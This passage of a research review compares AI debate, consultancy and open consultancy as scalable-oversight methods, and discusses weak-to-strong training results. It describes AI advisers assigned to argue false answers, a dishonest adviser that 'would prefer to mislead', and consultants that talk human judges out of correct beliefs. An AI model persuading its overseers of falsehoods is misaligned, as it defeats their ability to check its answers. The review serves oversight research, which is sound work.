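The design still gives some support to debate as a way of choosing evidence. In all these experiments, two people or models with opposite aims chose the quotations, unlike in an ordinary search. When Michael's judges faced a single human adviser, they saw more new quotations per round than in a debate but were right only 74% of the time. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer in half the cases, and researchers disagree about whether that is a fair comparison. Still, the result suggests that an opponent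 brings out evidence that a dishonest adviser would leave out.

### Errors of reasoning

An overseer who can already read all of a computer program or proof learns nothing new from quotations. The overseer needs help noticing that a particular step is wrong, and then has to judge whether the objection to it is sound.

The hidden-text experiments test this ability only slightly. Judges must choose between two readings of the same quotations, which takes some reasoning, but faulty logic was rarely a factor in their mistakes. Khan and colleagues examined the cases that human judges got wrong after a debate. In 67% of them, the debater with the right answer had chosen quotations badly, while an invalid leap of logic by the judge contributed to only 2%. In the AI-judged debates, the judge and debaters were the same model, so the judge could reason as well as the debaters but didn't have the story.

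Khan and colleagues had also tried debate without hiding anything from the judge. GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions, including MMLU, and did worse on nine of them than when it answered the questions directly. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Replacing the judge with a weaker model, Claude 2, brought no improvement either.

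These failures are not strong evidence that debate cannot correct reasoning. Debaters that had to defend a wrong answer in mathematics or science often conceded, probably because their training encouraged honesty. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments and recommended trying again with better models.

### Why researchers hide the text

Language models draw on far more information than any person could learn, so a future overseer will often have to judge claims without knowing the relevant facts. Michael and colleagues hid a story from the judge to create that situation with people and models that exist today. Debates between people revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, which is encouraging if overseers will one day have to settle questions about material they could never read.

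A judge who already knows the subject can ignore the debate, and researchers then learn little about debate. Hiding the text prevents this by keeping the judge's unaided accuracy low. It also lets researchers use the most capable model available as the judge, instead of a weak one that may not follow the arguments.

These are good reasons to run the experiment, and they make it reasonably clear that the judges' accuracy came from the debate, but they don't make a large uplift surprising. A more informative comparison would give the unaided judge the same facts without the debate, as Parrish and colleagues did with quotations.

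The stand-in also works better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. A story is a fixed text that both debaters and the judge accept as the authority. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without verified quotations, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story and the judge would have no way to find out. But much of a model's knowledge comes from patterns in its training data, with no single source to quote. Michael and colleagues raise the same concern about expert intuition, which even an honest debater may not be able to justify in a few sentences.

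### Later tests with visible material

The AI results above come from models released in 2023 and early 2024, which had obvious weaknesses as debaters. In Michael's experiment, GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used, and judges found it much worse than people at answering an opponent's points. Khan's human judges were less accurate when weaker models debated, so these results are weak evidence of how well debate would work with current models.

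Later research has moved towards tasks where the judge can see the material, including work by Kenton and colleagues, who found smaller gains over consultancy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* used programming problems and abstract puzzles, and showed the judge both the problem and the proposed solution. A critic could agree or disagree with the solution, and the judge then decided whether it was correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts in the three most capable of the five pairings of models. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and adding it did not improve the verdicts.

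## Debate compared with a single AI adviser

Many debate experiments also test a rival method, usually consultancy, in which one AI argues for one answer. Researchers then report how far debate came out ahead:

gain over the rival = accuracy with debate − accuracy with the rival method

Comparing debate with a single AI adviser suits a developer who has already decided to use a strong model's help and only has to choose how. It also reduces the weak baseline problem, because both methods give the judge information from the strong model. But the gain from debate is the difference between the judge's scores under the two methods, so an experimenter who runs the adviser condition badly will inflate it. Debate can also beat the single adviser even when the judge would do better with no help.

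### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with both consultancy and unaided judging. They turned nine existing question sets into two-choice questions and used 128 from each. Three sets hide an article from the judge, as in the QuALITY experiments. Five contain text questions on subjects including school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, with nothing hidden from the judge. The ninth combines college-level questions with images, which the judge also sees.

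Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, the only judge that could read images. The consultant argued each question twice, once for the right answer and once for the wrong one.

Debate beat this form of consultancy on every task. The results were mixed when the baseline was a judge answering directly. When an article was hidden, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, but all the judges did better still when they could read the article. On text questions with nothing hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), and made Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 less accurate. Debate made no significant difference on the image questions (p = 0.11).

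The one positive result on the open text questions is weak evidence, because four independent tests of a method with no effect would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 19% of the time (own arithmetic).

Kenton and colleagues published the accuracies as charts without exact values, so uplift and PGR can't be calculated exactly, but the order of the scores gives a rough idea of both. On the hidden articles, three judges scored between their accuracy without the article and their accuracy with it, so their PGR was between 0 and 1. On the open text questions, uplift was positive for one judge and negative for two.

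Kenton and colleagues consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 the most informative judges. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was as capable as the debaters it judged. With the two most informative judges, debate had a small benefit or none. One reason may be that developers train models to answer questions much more than to judge debates.

Some of the debates contained the help the judge needed. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, and traced 11 of the errors to faulty logic by the judge. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument.

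### An adviser forced to defend the wrong answer

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *Open consultancy* (2024), Fabien Roger had already urged researchers to replace it with a stronger one. In his version, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, and training rewards it for convincing the judge. After training, the consultant's choice becomes the final answer.

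Roger argues that if the best case for the truth is more convincing than the best case for a falsehood, the adviser earns the most reward by defending the truth, even if it would prefer to mislead. Ordinary consultancy depends on the same condition, since a judge who finds false arguments just as convincing can't do better than chance. When the condition fails, an adviser that wants to mislead can be wrong every time, while one with randomly assigned sides leaves the judge at about 50% accuracy. Roger replies that anyone who knew a question was like this should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI.

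He also describes a case in which open consultancy beats debate. Suppose true arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's reaction to any one argument varies widely and unpredictably. If the average advantage is a fifth of the standard deviation, the judge will prefer the true argument in only 56% of debates (own calculation). In open consultancy, the adviser's best policy is still to defend the truth every time, so its answers will all be right.

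One of the researchers behind the earlier debate experiments defended random assignment in the comments. If an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can reach 90% accuracy by always deferring, without supervising anything. Random assignment starts both methods at 50%, so any accuracy above that reflects information the judge gained from the method. The researcher had never meant random assignment as a practical way to get answers, and thought open consultancy should be compared with a debate in which the models also choose their answers.

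Roger accepted ordinary consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work. For people asking how best to use an expert they don't trust, he still wanted debate compared with the best available alternative. This distinction seems right, because debate outperforming a consultant that is assigned a side shows that an opposing voice helps the judge, but is no reason to choose debate over an adviser that picks its own side.

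Khan, who led the hidden-text experiments with AI debaters, raised a different objection, that how convincing an argument is depends on the method. An AI arguing alone could make equally plausible cases that the square root of 3 is rational and that it is irrational, and a non-expert judge might accept either. In a debate, the judge has to compare the two. If the comparison exposes the flaw, the true answer may win debates without being more convincing than the false one in consultancy, and Roger's condition would fail where the gap in expertise is widest. Roger replied that when this starts to matter is an empirical question.

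### How the choice of adviser changes the result

Suppose a judge accepts an adviser's claim 80% of the time when it is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. There are two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong claim means choosing the right answer. If the adviser is right on a share *p* of the questions,

accuracy = 0.8 × *p* + 0.4 × (1 − *p*)

A debate on the same questions gives the judge 70% accuracy. The numbers are invented.

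| Adviser and judge | Accuracy | Debate at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser's side assigned at random (*p* = 0.5) | 60% | 10 points ahead |
| Adviser picks its side and is right 90% of the time | 76% | 6 points behind |
| Same adviser, but the judge accepts every claim | 90% | 20 points behind |

The first two rows have the same judge, who is equally bad at catching wrong claims in both. The second score is 16 points higher only because the adviser is wrong less often. Debate and consultancy would tie if the adviser were right 75% of the time.

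The judge in the third row scores highest, and is the only one that would meet a 90% bar, because it does what Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call OpenTrust. An experimenter who lets the adviser choose therefore has to report separately how the judge did when the adviser was right and when it was wrong.

Kenton and colleagues simulated a consultant that chooses its own side by reusing existing conversations in which the consultant happened to be defending the answer it would have given itself. The consultant's preferred answer was right on 88% of the questions with hidden articles, 84% of the open text questions and 71% of the image questions. For "open debate", they treated one debater as having chosen its side in the same way.

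Judges believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they were somewhat less likely to accept a right choice but much more likely to reject a wrong one. Overall accuracy was higher with consultancy on questions about the hidden articles and, for the weaker judges, on the other questions too.

The invented numbers show how both findings can be true. A judge who accepted 80% of claims, regardless of whether they were right, would score 74% with the second adviser, which is higher than the score with debate.

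The accuracy figures for open consultancy were at first too low. Kenton and colleagues discovered, after a comment from Roger, that they had used the weak judge's own answers to decide which side the consultant would have picked. They published corrected charts in July 2024.

These results don't test Roger's full proposal, because nobody had trained the consultant to be convincing. He gave a 70% probability that open consultancy would beat debate on QuALITY after such training.

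### Code and puzzles that the judge can see

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal, May 2026) uses open consultancy as its main baseline. In this setup, a strong model writes a solution and defends it over two rounds, and a judge then accepts or rejects it. In the debate version, the judge also hears from a critic, which is the same model in another role.

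The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, with hidden tests as ground truth, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must infer the rule and produce the exact output for a new grid.

To avoid rewarding judges who approve everything, Elasky and colleagues measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy. It is the average of two scores, one for each kind of solution:

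F1 for wrong solutions = 2 × wrong solutions rejected / (all solutions rejected + all wrong solutions)

F1 for right solutions = 2 × right solutions accepted / (all solutions accepted + all right solutions)

A perfect judge has a macro-F1 of 1. If 80% of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything has 80% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.44 (own arithmetic). In the table, one point of gain is 0.01.

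| Task | Strong model | Judge | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.69 | 0.83 | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.77* | 0.91* | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.62* | 0.77* | +15.7 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.78 | 0.79 | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.73* | 0.74* | −0.2 points |

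Asterisks mark this report's own calculations from the published error rates. The last row is approximate because its consultancy run covered more problems. The gains come from Elasky and colleagues, who compared the same problems under both methods. Only the first three gains are statistically significant.

Elasky and colleagues report that significant gains ranged from 7 to 16 points. The 7-point gain comes from rerunning the first pairing with simpler instructions for the judge.

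The pairing with the largest gain had one of the lowest scores after debate. Its Opus judge reached 0.77, about what the gpt-oss judge scored with consultancy alone, although on a different task. On plain accuracy, only the Gemini judge exceeded a 90% threshold after debate, with 91.7% (own calculation).

### Wrong solutions that the judge accepts

Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions. On the three pairings where debate helped, wrongly accepted solutions fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all solutions. The next table gives them as a share of wrong solutions only. It also includes a judge who saw the solution with no arguments for or against it, the closest here to an unaided judge. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

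| Strong model and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 65% | 61% | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 36% | 49% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 40% | 70% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 32% | 38% | 43% |

The fall from consultancy to debate is 23 to 28 points on the first three pairings, much larger than the published figures suggest. The judges still accepted between a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions, so a developer who used their verdicts as rewards would reinforce many errors.

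For the Opus judge, whether debate reduced these errors depends on the baseline. It accepted 70% of wrong solutions after hearing the adviser, 47% after a debate, and 40% when it saw the solution alone. The adviser's arguments made the judge more likely to accept wrong solutions, and adding a critic reversed most of that increase. Compared with no arguments, debate helped this judge by reducing the share of right solutions it rejected from 35% to 1% (own arithmetic).

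### How a weak rival inflates the gain

Elasky and colleagues judged the first pairing's transcripts again with simpler instructions and with a larger judge, keeping the solutions and arguments the same. PGR here is this report's own calculation, with consultancy as the floor and a perfect score of 1 as the ceiling.

| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
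| 35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | +14.0 points | 0.46 |
| 35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | +7.3 points | 0.32 |
| 122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | +3.3 points | 0.16 |
| 122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | +1.9 points (not significant) | 0.11 |

Debate's score barely changed, but its gain over consultancy fell from 14.0 points to 1.9 because consultancy improved. In every row, debate would pass a fixed bar of 0.8 and fail one of 0.9.

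The original instructions told the judge to treat the adviser's defence as biased and to work through an example independently. With no critic to consult, the smaller judge tended to overrule correct solutions. Elasky and colleagues concluded that the first gain "was inflated by a depressed consultancy floor" and considered 7.3 points the more reliable estimate.

That seems fair, since simpler instructions require no extra resources. The smaller gains with the 122B judge are less relevant to oversight, because that judge was as large as the model it was judging. However, simpler instructions lowered the gpt-oss judge's scores under both methods, so experimenters would have to tune the rival for each judge as carefully as they tune debate.

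Errors in the ground truth can also distort the comparison. In earlier experiments by Elasky and Nakasako on another set of programming tasks, judges appeared to accept 90% of wrong programs after debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the program. The researchers traced much of this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions, which could make a reasonable program count as wrong. They had AI models review all 1,140 tasks, and the models flagged problems in 57%.

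### When adding a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution, and the judge must check what the critic says.

In the three successful pairings, the critic's macro-F1 was 12 to 19 points higher than that judge's. In the other two, it was about 6 points lower for gpt-oss and 0.7 points higher for the smaller Qwen models (own arithmetic, except the 0.7). The strong model was better at checking solutions than at writing them in all five pairings, so this advantage alone was not enough for success.

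Claude Opus reviewed the judges' reasoning and found that the successful judges did their own checking in at least 78% of correct verdicts, whatever the method. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. In one case, its critic correctly warned that a program would fail when the input was zero. The judge wrongly replied that the program had a special rule for zero and declared the program correct with 99% confidence.

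By contrast, Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that asking judges to reason before giving a verdict either made no difference or lowered accuracy. They suspected that weak judges used their own reasoning to dismiss better arguments. The successful judges in the newer study are much more capable, which may be why independent checking helped them.

Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings can support a hypothesis but not establish a law. The two conditions held or failed together, so the data can't show whether either would be enough alone. The more capable pairings were also the ones that benefited, so the conditions may partly reflect general ability. The puzzle results come from only 120 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the Opus gain runs from 6 to 26 points.

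The back-and-forth of debate made no measurable difference. Judges who saw only the critic's opening verdict did as well as those who read the full exchange, at about a third of the cost for the first Qwen pairing. The gain over consultancy is therefore evidence that a second opinion helps, but only weak evidence that debate does. A second adviser did not replace the critic, since with two advisers the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly and the smaller one got worse.

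### Debate as the method to beat

Researchers proposing newer methods now use debate as the baseline. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with two advisers who disagree about an expert-level question. The advisers look for the point that causes their disagreement rather than defending fixed positions, and either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then gives a verdict. Judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate.

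The 12.9-point gain is as large as most of those above, but the debate baseline was very weak. Jiang and colleagues used only questions on which exactly one of the two advisers started with the right answer, so a judge who tossed a coin between the two answers would have scored 50%, slightly more than the judges did after a debate. A score of 62.1% is also far too low for a developer to rely on the verdicts.

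The new method has the same weakness as an adviser that picks its own side. When the two advisers agree, the judge will usually accept their answer, so the score depends largely on whether the advisers are honest and competent. Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and say that a dishonest model would make both their method and debate vulnerable.

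## Debate before judges who start out wrong

People's accuracy can improve significantly with debate and still end up close to chance. This happened in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), where Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues asked 507 people to choose between two statements before and after reading arguments about them.

The 100 pairs of statements cover ten developments that most people know little about, such as controlled nuclear fusion, mirror molecules and exascale computing. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, and each made three arguments of up to 100 words. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from and relied on the model's knowledge. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy.

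| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% | −2.5 points |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 points |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | +7.9 points |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | +11.0 points |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | +3.8 points |

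The last two sample sizes were calculated for this report from the published percentages. The samples in the five experiments add up to 493 people, 14 fewer than the stated total.

### How the mix of judges sets the floor

Before seeing the two statements, each judge answered a more general question, such as whether anyone has built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Carro and colleagues call judges "grounded" if they answered correctly and "erroneous" if they didn't. They aimed for roughly equal numbers of each, and randomly removed responses from the larger group where necessary.

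A judge's general belief about supersonic aircraft affects which specific statement they choose. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. A judge who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will find the false statement more plausible.

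If almost all the judges had started out right, the experiment could have shown little except debate leading judges to abandon correct answers. Because half started with a wrong belief, the researchers could count changes in both directions. They also wanted judges in each experiment to start with similar beliefs so that they could compare methods.

Balancing the groups tends to put the floor near chance. Suppose that a share *a* of each group picks the statement that fits its general belief. Grounded judges are then right with probability *a* and erroneous judges with probability 1 − *a*, so

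floor = 0.5 × *a* + 0.5 × (1 − *a*) = 50%

for any value of *a*. In the debate experiment, the groups were almost equal in size (47 and 45), but 80% of erroneous judges picked the statement that fitted their belief, compared with 61.7% of grounded judges. This is why the floor was 41.3%.

The mix also affects the results after the debate. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among grounded judges and from 20.0% to 44.4% among erroneous judges. A study of only erroneous judges would have reported an uplift of 24.4 points, almost three times the 8.5 points for grounded judges, even though the erroneous judges still did worse than guessing after the debate. The overall uplift of 16.3 points and final accuracy of 57.6% might not apply to overseers with a different mix of beliefs.

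### A significant gain that ends near chance

In the debate experiment, 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. Carro and colleagues compared these two counts using McNemar's test, which leaves out everyone who kept their answer. After correcting for the number of tests they ran, they got p = .028.

That p-value is evidence that accuracy changed, but it doesn't measure how good the final accuracy was. The group started below chance, so the first 8.7 points of its 16.3-point gain only brought it up to 50%. It finished with 53 of 92 answers right, and the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is about 47% to 67%. A test of the final accuracy against 50% gives p = 0.175 (own arithmetic). This experiment alone therefore doesn't rule out that judges were no better than chance after the debate.

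However, only four of the 38 judges who were right at the start switched to the wrong answer. If they had been guessing at random, about 19 would have.

Participants in the two discussion experiments judged a debate individually before discussing it, so their individual judgments can be pooled with those from the main debate experiment. Accuracy among the resulting 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. The confidence interval for the final figure is 53% to 64%, and the test against chance gives p = 0.002 (own arithmetic). Debate therefore probably left people somewhat more accurate than chance.

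The pooled uplift is only 10.2 points, though, and the main experiment's larger figure is probably due in part to an unusually low start. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* explains that groups with extreme first scores tend to move towards the average when measured again, and that it is easy to credit a programme with the change.

Combining several people's answers produced the highest accuracy. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people from these three experiments into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted their votes. When confident votes counted for more, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% (p = .028). The confidence interval for the final figure is about 54% to 75% (own arithmetic), so these groups beat chance. This result does not independently confirm the main one, because many of the same people are in both. Starting beliefs still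 mattered a great deal, since groups with a grounded majority reached 86.1% and groups with an erroneous majority 44.4%.

Discussing the debate was less useful than voting. Accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% afterwards, while people's average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

If a developer required 75% accuracy, halfway between guessing and a perfect score, individual judges and voting groups would both fail. When Carro and colleagues kept only answers given with a confidence of at least 85, accuracy reached 75.0%, but only 27.6% of the answers remained.

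### Was debate better than consultancy?

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves people's accuracy and consultancy does not, because separate before-and-after tests found a significant change for debate but not for consultancy. This is weaker evidence than it seems. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, simulated 10,000 trials of two equally effective treatments. In 37% of the trials, one group changed significantly and the other did not. They recommend comparing the groups directly, preferably adjusting for their starting points.

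The adjustment matters because the consultancy group started ten points higher than the debate group. About two of those points come from its mix of judges, 60% of whom were grounded. Most of the rest come from the erroneous judges, who were right 37.5% of the time before consultancy and 20.0% before debate (own arithmetic).

| Comparison (own arithmetic) | Debate's lead over consultancy | p |
|---|---|---|
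| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | 0.24 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answers | 12.2 points | 0.08 |
| Change from first answers | 18.8 points | 0.03 |

The second row gives the average of two differences, one among judges who started right and one among judges who started wrong, weighted by the number of judges in each group. None of the p-values is corrected for multiple tests.

The adjusted comparison is probably the fairest. Final accuracy alone ignores the debate group's low start, while the change from first answers credits debate with any rise that would have happened anyway because the group started low. On this evidence, debate probably beat consultancy, but 172 people are too few to be confident. The groups may also have differed in other ways. For example, average pay was £16.93 an hour in the debate experiment and £11.48 in the consultancy experiment.

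The debate group gained more overall than the consultancy group, but only because debate kept more judges from abandoning a right answer. Among those who started right, 89% still had the right answer after a debate, compared with 56% after a consultancy. Among those who started wrong, debate corrected 35% and consultancy 41% (own arithmetic). Consultancy probably did worse with judges who started right because a consultant defending a false statement can talk people out of a correct belief with nobody there to object.

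*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), the closest earlier study, shows a similar pattern in a larger sample. Its 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged claims about the disease as true or false. GPT-4o argued the cases and could cite sources. People with mainstream views kept 87% of their initially right answers after a debate and 64% after a consultancy. Debate corrected 43% of wrong answers and consultancy 42% (own arithmetic).

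Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy, over 448 sessions with each method. Rahman and colleagues compared the final accuracies and found a significant difference of about ten points, close to the 8.9 points above. Their sample was much larger, but each person judged several claims, so the sessions were not fully independent.

The two debate results also rank differently by uplift and by accuracy. Debate's uplift was 6.9 points in the COVID-19 study, less than half the 16.3 points in Carro and colleagues' study. But verdicts after a debate were right 70.1% of the time in the COVID-19 study and 57.6% of the time in Carro and colleagues' study, both below 75%.

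### Models that already know the answers

Carro and colleagues also gave the debates to language models, after asking each for its own answer. The study has no expert score, so PGR is calculated with a ceiling of 100%. The uplifts come from the published accuracies, and the last two columns were calculated for this report.

| Judge | Before | After debate | Uplift | PGR | Bar of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
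| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 points | 0.28 | 17.4 points short |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% | +5.6 points | 0.37 | passes by 15.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% | +3.0 points | 0.43 | passes by 21.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% | −6.3 points | −0.43 | passes by 4.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 points | −0.90 | 27.5 points short |

Human judges rank first by uplift, while Gemini 3 Flash ranks first by PGR. Claude Sonnet 4 passes the bar even though it became less accurate, and the human judges fail it even though they became more accurate. Claude's decline could be due to chance (p = .068), as could Gemini's improvement (p = .16). GPT-5.2's gain was significant (p = .044), and so was Gemma's loss.

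Claude's result best illustrates why Carro and colleagues measure change from prior belief. Claude scored 78.95% with the debate but higher without it, probably because the facts were in its training data. Someone who saw only the 78.95% might conclude that debate had helped a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Direct answering, the baseline Kenton and colleagues used, would also show that Claude did better without the debate, but for people it requires a second group, which may happen to know more or less than the first. Measuring change from prior belief avoids this problem by comparing each judge's answers before and after the debate.

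Carro and colleagues then tried to make the models start out wrong. They instructed each model to hold either the true or the false general belief and showed it the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5% with the true belief and fell from 16.7% to 5.6% with the false one. Its average accuracy after debate across the two beliefs was 52.5%, lower than the 57.6% for people. Its verdicts should not have depended so heavily on its starting belief if it could tell from the arguments alone which side was right. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but it was still wrong about four times in five.

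These results are hard to interpret because the model was told to answer from its assigned perspective but also allowed to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results may reflect how each model handled that conflict. A model told to believe something may also behave quite differently from a person who believes it.

The smaller models favoured whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama-3.1-8B was right 74.4% of the time before the debate. After it, the model was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. An experimenter who always put the true side first would have reported a gain of about nine points, but averaged across both orders, accuracy fell by almost 12 points (own arithmetic). Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

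### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

A judge's first answer is a good baseline for measuring whether reading the debate changed anything, but not for identifying which part of the debate was responsible. In the exchange about supersonic flight, the debater defending the true statement mentions that Concorde began commercial service in 1976. That fact alone may be enough to change the answer of a judge who remembers Concorde, and no group in the study received such facts without the arguments.

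The comparison between people and models is also less clear than the paper's title suggests. People had almost 59 points of room to improve and GPT-5.2 had 15, so equal uplifts were unlikely. GPT-5.2 still improved significantly, and by PGR it improved more than the people did. The models also differed from the people in how much they knew and how far their abilities fell short of the debaters'. Carro and colleagues did not vary these two factors separately. Their explanation, which they describe as tentative, is that debate works best at an intermediate gap in ability.

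The claim that the benefit carries over to related questions is weaker still. In that experiment, people read a debate on one subtopic and then answered a question about another. Their result of 58.4% was close to the 57.6% in the main experiment, but it was not significantly above chance. The confidence interval for the difference is −15 to +13 points, which is compatible with both full transfer and a substantial loss.

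Answering first may itself affect the result, for instance if people feel committed to their first choice. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* tested this kind of design in six studies and found that repeated questions caused little or no bias. This is somewhat reassuring, although reading a debate differs from answering a survey.

Finally, the scores depend on statements that Carro and colleagues wrote themselves and did not have experts check. At least one of the general beliefs looks debatable. The study counts as true the claim that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but a judge who takes "organ" to mean one that works in a patient could reasonably disagree. The study would classify that judge as wrong and count a debate that persuaded them to accept the official answer as a correction.

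## Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Most of the debate experiments end with the judge's verdict. A developer who turns verdicts into training data also needs to know whether the trained model will repeat its supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues tested this by training strong models on labels from weaker ones.

A model trained on faulty labels could learn to reproduce their errors. Burns and colleagues hoped that the labels would only need to draw out knowledge the strong model already had from pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text.

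### How the experiment works

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that had only been pretrained. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For each language task, they trained a small model on the correct answers to half of the training examples, then had it label the other half with a probability for each answer. They trained a large model, which they call the "student", on those labels. They also trained a second copy of the large model on correct answers and used its performance as the ceiling.

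They did this for 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, on subjects such as ethics and common sense, where guessing gets 50% right. They ran similar experiments on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move, and on reward modelling, where it had to predict which of two chatbot responses a person preferred. Reward modelling is the closest of the three to real oversight, because developers use these predictions as the reward in RLHF.

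| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Most successful addition |
|---|---|---|
| Language | above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | confidence loss: from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the widest gap in size |
| Chess | near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the two models are close in size | training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the labels of the one before |
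| Reward modelling | about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | extra training on the text of the conversations: 0.1 to 0.2 higher |

The confidence loss changes what the student learns from. The training target becomes a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current verdict:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's verdict

For the largest students, α rises from 0 to 0.75 during the first fifth of training. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 but the student answers "yes", which counts as 1, then at α = 0.75 the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825 (own arithmetic). Training therefore moves the student towards its own answer, even though the supervisor's label favours "no".

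With the confidence loss, a GPT-4 model supervised by a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5's performance on the language tasks. But the loss made smaller students slightly worse. The loss also relied on a rule that half the student's verdicts in each batch must be "yes", which suits datasets the researchers had balanced in advance. Burns and colleagues report that this rule usually made little difference but helped significantly in a few cases.

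A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a PGR of 0, and Burns and colleagues expect ordinary training with unlimited data to produce this result. In practice, students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the supervisor's errors. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 0.15 over training to the end, but finding that point requires the correct answers, so the method isn't usable.

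Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for two reasons. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, so they may copy human errors more easily than the student models in these experiments copied a small model's errors. Many of the test questions resemble material in the pretraining data. A superhuman model may have abilities that no text demonstrated to it, and these could be harder to bring out. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against the correct answers many times during development, although they left GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of these checks.

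### Why the result is a fraction

Burns and colleagues count it as an advantage that their design works for any task and any pair of models, but accuracies from such varied experiments are hard to compare. A five-point gain means something different on yes-or-no questions, where guessing is right half the time, than on chess puzzles, where guessing is almost never right. Dividing by the gap puts all the results on one scale, so the researchers could take a median over 22 datasets and plot how it changed with model size.

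A small image-recognition experiment in the same paper shows something this scale does not measure. AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled pictures for two newer models that had learned from unlabelled images.

| Student | Supervisor | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | Uplift (own arithmetic) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | +4.1 points | 0.58 |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | +7.6 points | 0.42 |

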